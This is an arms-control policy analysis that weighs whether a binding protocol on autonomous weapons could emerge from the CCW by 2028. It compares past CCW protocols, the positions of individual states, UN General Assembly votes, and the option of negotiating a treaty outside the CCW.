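A binding protocol by 2028 is unlikely. The CCW has produced three binding agreements since the Cold War ended, and each time the United States had already decided it could accept the rules. Neither the United States nor Russia is close to accepting binding rules on autonomous weapons, so the most likely result in 2028 is an unfinished text and more time to work on it. Supporters could probably write a stronger treaty outside the CCW in about a year and a half, as happened with landmines and cluster munitions. But most of the countries whose wars could turn nuclear never joined those treaties.

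### Blinding lasers, mines and explosive remnants

Sweden and Switzerland began pressing for a ban on blinding lasers in 1986, when the weapons barely existed. The Pentagon resisted until September 1995, when it renounced lasers designed to blind people permanently. Six weeks later, the CCW parties adopted a protocol that bans only lasers "specifically designed" for that purpose, so armies could keep the lasers they valued, such as those that measure distances, guide bombs or disable sensors.

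Mines were harder to agree on because many armies relied on them. The same Review Conference failed to reach agreement on them in 1995 and took two more sessions to finish, in May 1996. The parties tightened the rules instead of banning the weapon. Anti-personnel mines had to be detectable, and those outside marked and guarded areas had to self-destruct. The United States already had self-destructing mines, so much of the burden fell on others. Governments could delay the hardest requirements for nine years, as China did.

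The protocol on explosive remnants of war is the most encouraging precedent. In December 2001 a Review Conference asked experts to discuss the problem. A year later the parties told them to negotiate "an instrument", without specifying that it would be binding, and in November 2003 an ordinary annual meeting adopted a binding protocol. The experts on autonomous weapons also have two years, and the parties have again left the legal status open. But the 2003 protocol doesn't ban any weapons. It deals mostly with clearing up after a war, it qualifies many duties with phrases such as "where feasible", and its technical annex is voluntary.

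| Protocol | Adopted | Took effect | US joined | Russia joined | China joined | India joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | October 1995 | July 1998 | 2009 | 1999 | 1998 | 1999 |
| Amended mines | May 1996 | December 1998 | 1999 | 2005 | 1998 | 1999 |
| Explosive remnants | November 2003 | November 2006 | 2009 | 2008 | 2010 | 2005 |

Each protocol took two and a half to three years to take effect. At that pace, a protocol adopted in November 2028 would take effect in the second half of 2031, and some of the large military powers might take years longer to join.

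### The cluster munitions protocol that failed

In 2011 the CCW parties tried to agree on rules for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. The draft would have banned those made before 1980 and allowed many newer ones, some only for a transition period. The United States supported the draft and said it would immediately ban more than two million US weapons.

This time the countries that wanted stronger rules blocked consensus. Many had already joined a separate 2008 treaty that banned nearly all cluster munitions, and about fifty governments said they could not accept the draft. They feared that a weaker agreement would make weapons they had just outlawed look legitimate.

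The American argument was reasonable, because the draft would have bound countries that were never going to join the 2008 treaty. But opponents were also right that it would have given legal cover to the newer weapons those countries were most likely to use. The same dispute could recur if supporters of rules on autonomous weapons write their own treaty first and the CCW then produces a weaker one.

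### Do autonomous weapons resemble the successes?

The CCW's past successes required the major military powers to give up little that they wanted to keep. Autonomous weapons do not fit this pattern well. Russia and Ukraine are both building drones that can finish an attack after jamming cuts the radio link, and neither would consider that ability marginal. Autonomy is also harder to isolate than a laser built to blind, because it is a function in air defences, torpedoes, sea mines and drones, and a software update can add it to a weapon that an army already owns.

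The CCW is also closer to a protocol than it looks. The September 2026 elements mostly restate existing law, so putting them in a treaty would require the major powers to give up less than the 1996 rules on mines did. All of the major powers accepted the wording, but several refused to put it in a binding treaty, or even to accept the word "negotiate".

A government has reason to block even text this mild if it expects later rounds to be stricter. A protocol would bring regular meetings where supporters could press for amendments, as happened with mines between 1980 and 1996.

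### The United States and the Pentagon directive

The United States holds that existing law is enough and that autonomous functions can spare civilians. The Biden and Trump administrations have both opposed a treaty. In 2023 the Biden administration promoted a voluntary declaration on military AI, which more than fifty countries endorsed. The Trump administration has been less willing to support even non-binding texts at the UN. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States voted for a resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025.

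At the September 2026 preparatory meeting, American diplomats said that developing an instrument would take more annual sessions, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and "almost certainly a multi-year mandate", according to the United Nations transcript. These requests are sensible for a technical subject, but they would also delay any decision on whether the instrument should be legally binding.

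The main US rules on autonomous weapons are in Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most weapons that select their own targets, before development and again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt, including some defences supervised by a crew, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

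The update to the US directive on autonomous weapons that President Trump ordered in June 2026 had not appeared by late September, so the 2023 version was still the latest public text. While the revision is pending, American negotiators have little reason to accept an international rule that the new directive might drop. The revision is also a good argument for a treaty, because a president can replace an internal directive in three months without asking any other country.

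### Russia and China

Russia opposes any new restriction. It told the September meeting that the expert group "should remain a forum for discussions", so its refusal in November to accept the word "negotiate" repeated a position it had already announced, although delegates may have hoped that position was a bargaining tactic. The war in Ukraine has probably hardened it, because jamming makes autonomy more useful and any agreed rule would give Ukraine's supporters another basis for accusing Russia.

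China's position is less clear. It supports developing rules within the CCW, including its own very narrow ban on "unacceptable" weapons, but in September it asked only for a "mutually acceptable mandate". China can sound open at little risk because Russia and the United States are blocking progress. Until one of them stops, nobody will know whether China would accept a substantive protocol.

### India, Israel and Türkiye

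India called the September elements "a strong and carefully balanced foundation" but wanted the experts to keep deliberating and to compare how governments apply them. It worries that rules could stigmatise new technology or impede legitimate research, a common concern among countries still building their own industries.

Israel said little in September beyond insisting that the elements did not prejudge the nature of any agreement. It opposed binding measures at the Review Conference, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Israel also makes the Harpy, a drone that since the 1990s has been able to search for and attack radars without an operator, so a strict rule would affect its exports.

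Türkiye, another large drone exporter, went further than either. According to the United Nations transcript, it does not want the group's work to be even "a step towards" a binding instrument and would accept only a "framework" that records where governments agree.

### Europe and the majority

European governments disagree mostly about how much to risk for a treaty. Austria, Belgium and Ireland wanted to start negotiating a protocol at once. Switzerland wants a binding instrument but would accept a mix of binding and political commitments, and Norway also wanted room for practical guidelines. France said the next mandate "could be" one for negotiations but offered to work on any version that could win consensus. Britain spoke of "broad support" and preserving the consensus already achieved, and did not ask for a treaty.

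France and Germany had nonetheless joined Brazil, Denmark, Finland and other states in declaring themselves "ready to move ahead towards negotiations" on the experts' text, in a working paper published by the CCW (2025). States that support negotiating inside the CCW may not support doing so in a forum that excludes the United States.

The majority's main argument is that a decade of discussion has not settled the matter and more won't either. Mexico, New Zealand and the Philippines asked in September for a mandate to negotiate, and African members of the CCW made a similar appeal through Algeria. The Philippines added that the subject should not belong mainly to the great military powers.

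The opponents of a binding instrument are few, but they are some of the most active delegations. Stop Killer Robots put the number of outright opponents worldwide at about a dozen (Edwards 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). Automated Decision Research counted 26 countries that spoke at least five times at the experts' March 2026 session. Of these, thirteen had supported a binding instrument, eight did not support one and five had not declared a position.

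### A binding protocol by 2028

A protocol that passed by consensus would probably contain a description of autonomous weapons, general duties on human judgement and control, and a requirement for legal review. It might also ban weapons that are already illegal, along the lines of China's five criteria. It probably would not include failure rates, inspections or a ban on weapons that target people. Supporters could put good testing practices in a voluntary annex, as the parties did in 2003.

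Russia, which has refused even to accept the word "negotiate", would first have to accept a binding text. The United States would also have to change its position, and an election is unlikely to bring that about by the 2028 deadline, because the next president takes office in January 2029. The Senate would then have to approve the protocol by a two-thirds majority before the United States could join.

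A shock could speed up negotiations. If an armed group killed hundreds of people with autonomous drones, or two navies lost ships to a software error, governments might want rules they had rejected a year earlier. The Pentagon's change of policy in 1995 shows that a major power can change its position quickly. The United States might also decide, as it did with mines, that a protocol would make others meet standards it already follows. But in September its diplomats helped weaken clauses that resembled the Pentagon's own directive, so the difficulty of complying is probably not their main objection.

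### A non-binding text

A political declaration or set of guidelines is more plausible. It would probably repeat the September elements and add advice on legal reviews, training and testing, perhaps with a voluntary exchange of national practice. Because it would not be legally binding, it could also include some details that negotiators removed, such as reviews after a software update.

The United States would find this easy to accept in principle, although it had not planned on a first version until the end of 2029. Russia might agree if the text let each government decide the form of human control. The treaty's supporters would be harder to persuade. They may fear that a declaration would end the CCW's work on the subject, and any one of them could refuse, as about fifty governments did in 2011.

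One compromise would be a declaration that commits governments to reconsider a protocol by a fixed date. Supporters of a protocol have accepted weak texts before, most recently in September and November, when the alternative was no text at all. In 2028 they may have the option of negotiating a treaty outside the CCW.

### No agreement

If nothing changes, the experts will probably reach 2028 with agreed paragraphs on some subjects, disputed text on others and no recommendation on legal status. The easiest decision would then be to extend the mandate, perhaps to the next Review Conference in 2031, the date the United States originally wanted for the final report.

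This seems the most likely outcome because opponents wouldn't have to accept a treaty and supporters wouldn't have to settle for a declaration. The experts also have only 20 days of meetings, and they needed 30 to agree on the much less ambitious elements. The talks could also collapse completely, especially if Russia and the European Union are still arguing over observers' speaking rights.

In September, Panama doubted that a group that repeated the same discussions was worth its cost, and proposed cutting such a group to five days of meetings a year. Other supporters may reach the same conclusion in 2028.

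### A majority can call a conference under Article 8

Supporters have another option within the CCW. Under Article 8, a government can propose a protocol to the UN Secretary-General, who asks the parties for their views. If a majority agrees, he must convene a conference open to all states, including those outside the CCW. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) puts the threshold at 65 parties and presents this as the route to take if consensus fails. Panama told the preparatory meeting that the idea was worth exploring.

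By early September, 70 parties had backed negotiations on the experts' text, five more than a conference would need. Some of them might not support a conference called over the objections of the United States and Russia, so the real margin could be smaller or negative.

Even if states called a conference, they would still disagree about whether it could adopt a protocol by vote. Supporters could rely on the UN's 1995 legal advice, but opponents would reject it. If a majority adopted a protocol over their objections, it would be much like a treaty made outside the CCW, except that states would also dispute its validity.

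### The General Assembly votes

A treaty made elsewhere would probably build on the support for UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons. In October 2026, 163 states voted for the latest resolution in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The table shows the earlier votes.

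| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Who opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| Full Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| Full Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Russia and the United States among them |
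| Full Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Russia and the United States among them |

The totals come from the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023*, Human Rights Watch, a United Nations press release, Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* and the UN General Assembly. Computer Weekly reported that China, North Korea, Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained in the first committee vote.

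These votes overstate support for a treaty, because the resolutions express concern and call for more talks. The United States voted for the first two while opposing binding rules. A better measure is the number of states that have at some point supported a binding instrument, which is 130 by Automated Decision Research's count and would be enough to write one. The Arms Trade Treaty is a useful model. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a consensus conference in March 2013, and within a week its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3.

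### How governments made the Ottawa and cluster munitions treaties

The treaty that bans anti-personnel mines grew out of frustration with the CCW. In October 1996, five months after the parties finished the amended protocol, Canada hosted a meeting of about fifty governments that wanted a ban. At the end, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting everyone back in December 1997 to sign a treaty.

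Austria drafted a treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and governments that supported a ban developed the draft at a series of conferences. The rules for the final negotiation in Oslo allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, so no country had a veto. The United States attended and asked for an exception for mines in Korea and a delay before the ban took effect. The other governments refused, and the United States withdrew. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa.

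Norway used the same method with cluster munitions. After the CCW's 2006 Review Conference failed to agree to start negotiations, Norway invited willing governments to Oslo in February 2007. They adopted a convention in Dublin in May 2008. It bans nearly all cluster munitions, but it lets members fight alongside allies that still use them, which made it easier for NATO countries to join.

Both treaties took less than a year and a half, in part because the governments that wanted weaker rules could not block them. If supporters began in 2027, they could finish a treaty on autonomous weapons before the CCW experts report. But they would need a government willing to host and lead the talks, as Canada and Norway did. The Express Tribune reported that "some observers and former military officials" told Reuters after the November conference that states should be ready to consider such a process.

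### More content, fewer powers

A treaty negotiated outside the CCW could address strategic risk much more fully than a protocol, because no state could veto its terms. Supporters could restore the clauses on predictability and self-modification and ban weapons that target people. They could also go beyond humanitarian law and require peacetime limits, incident reports, or a human decision before any autonomous attack on a missile submarine.

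The weakness of a treaty made elsewhere would be its membership. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and both Koreas all stayed out of the mine ban and the cluster munitions convention. They include both sides of the US rivalries with Russia and China, India's rivalries with Pakistan and China, and the conflict in Korea. If they also stayed out of an autonomous weapons treaty, its rules, such as one on how rival boats behave at a disputed reef, would apply to neither side in any of these rivalries.

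Pakistan has argued for a binding treaty longer and harder than most states. It supported strong rules in the CCW, where India would have to accept them too. Joining a treaty that India had rejected would be a large risk for Pakistan, and it stayed out of the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, as India did.

Singapore argued in September that a binding instrument without the states that have significant capabilities would "hardly be considered effective". This is mostly right about strategic risk. It is less convincing about protecting civilians, since a treaty among 100 countries could still keep weapons that target people out of those countries' armies and police forces.

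Europe is a partial exception. Britain, France and Germany joined both earlier treaties, and if they joined this one, their drones would follow stricter rules near Russian forces even though Russia's would not. That could prevent some accidents, because one side firing by mistake can start a clash. But the countries closest to Russia would be the least willing to accept a limit that Russia had refused.

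### Can a treaty influence countries that stay out?

Supporters reply that a treaty can change what non-members do, and the landmine ban is their best evidence. The United States never joined, but in 2014 it adopted most of the ban's restrictions everywhere except Korea. Trade in anti-personnel mines almost disappeared. Deaths and injuries from mines and explosive remnants fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,300 in 2013, as recorded by the Landmine Monitor, a research project linked to the campaign for the ban. Campaigners and investors also put pressure on companies, and in 2016 Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, announced that it would stop producing them.

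Some of the fall in mine exports and casualties would have happened without the Mine Ban Treaty. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, and several wars ended while casualties were falling. Still, the treaty probably made mines harder to defend politically, even in countries that kept them.

The two treaties' influence was weakest in war. Trump reversed the American limits on anti-personnel mines in 2020. Biden restored them in 2022, but in 2024 he sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which belonged to the treaty banning them. The United States had already sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023. Russia, which belongs to neither treaty, has used both weapons extensively.

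Members have also begun to leave. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine ban in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. All five border Russia and said they needed mines to deter an invasion. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its participation, although the treaty has no provision for that. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025. Most members of the mine ban remain, but the withdrawals show that governments may abandon a limit when they fear a neighbour that never accepted it, which is when strategic risk is highest.

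Finland joined the 2025 paper calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons while it was leaving the mine ban. The two decisions are consistent, because a CCW protocol would require Russia's agreement, and together they suggest that Finland might hesitate over a treaty that bound only its own side.

Stigma may also work less well on autonomous weapons. A mine is recognisable, and photographs of its victims helped turn voters against it. A drone that chose its own target can look the same as one an operator steered, and the army that sent it can say a person was in control. Members could try to restrict the sale of parts and software to non-members, but resale markets would make that hard, as the minicomputers in Russian drones suggest.

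A separate treaty could do more for relations between the powers by changing what they will accept in the CCW. In November 2006 the United States opposed negotiating on cluster munitions there. In June 2007, four months after Norway's first conference, it supported negotiations, evidently preferring rules it could help write to rules written without it. Russia and India want to keep autonomous weapons in the CCW, so a serious plan to negotiate elsewhere would give supporters of a treaty some of the leverage they lacked in November. If they finished a separate treaty, they would also have to decide whether to let a weaker CCW protocol through, which supporters of the cluster munitions treaty refused to do in 2011.
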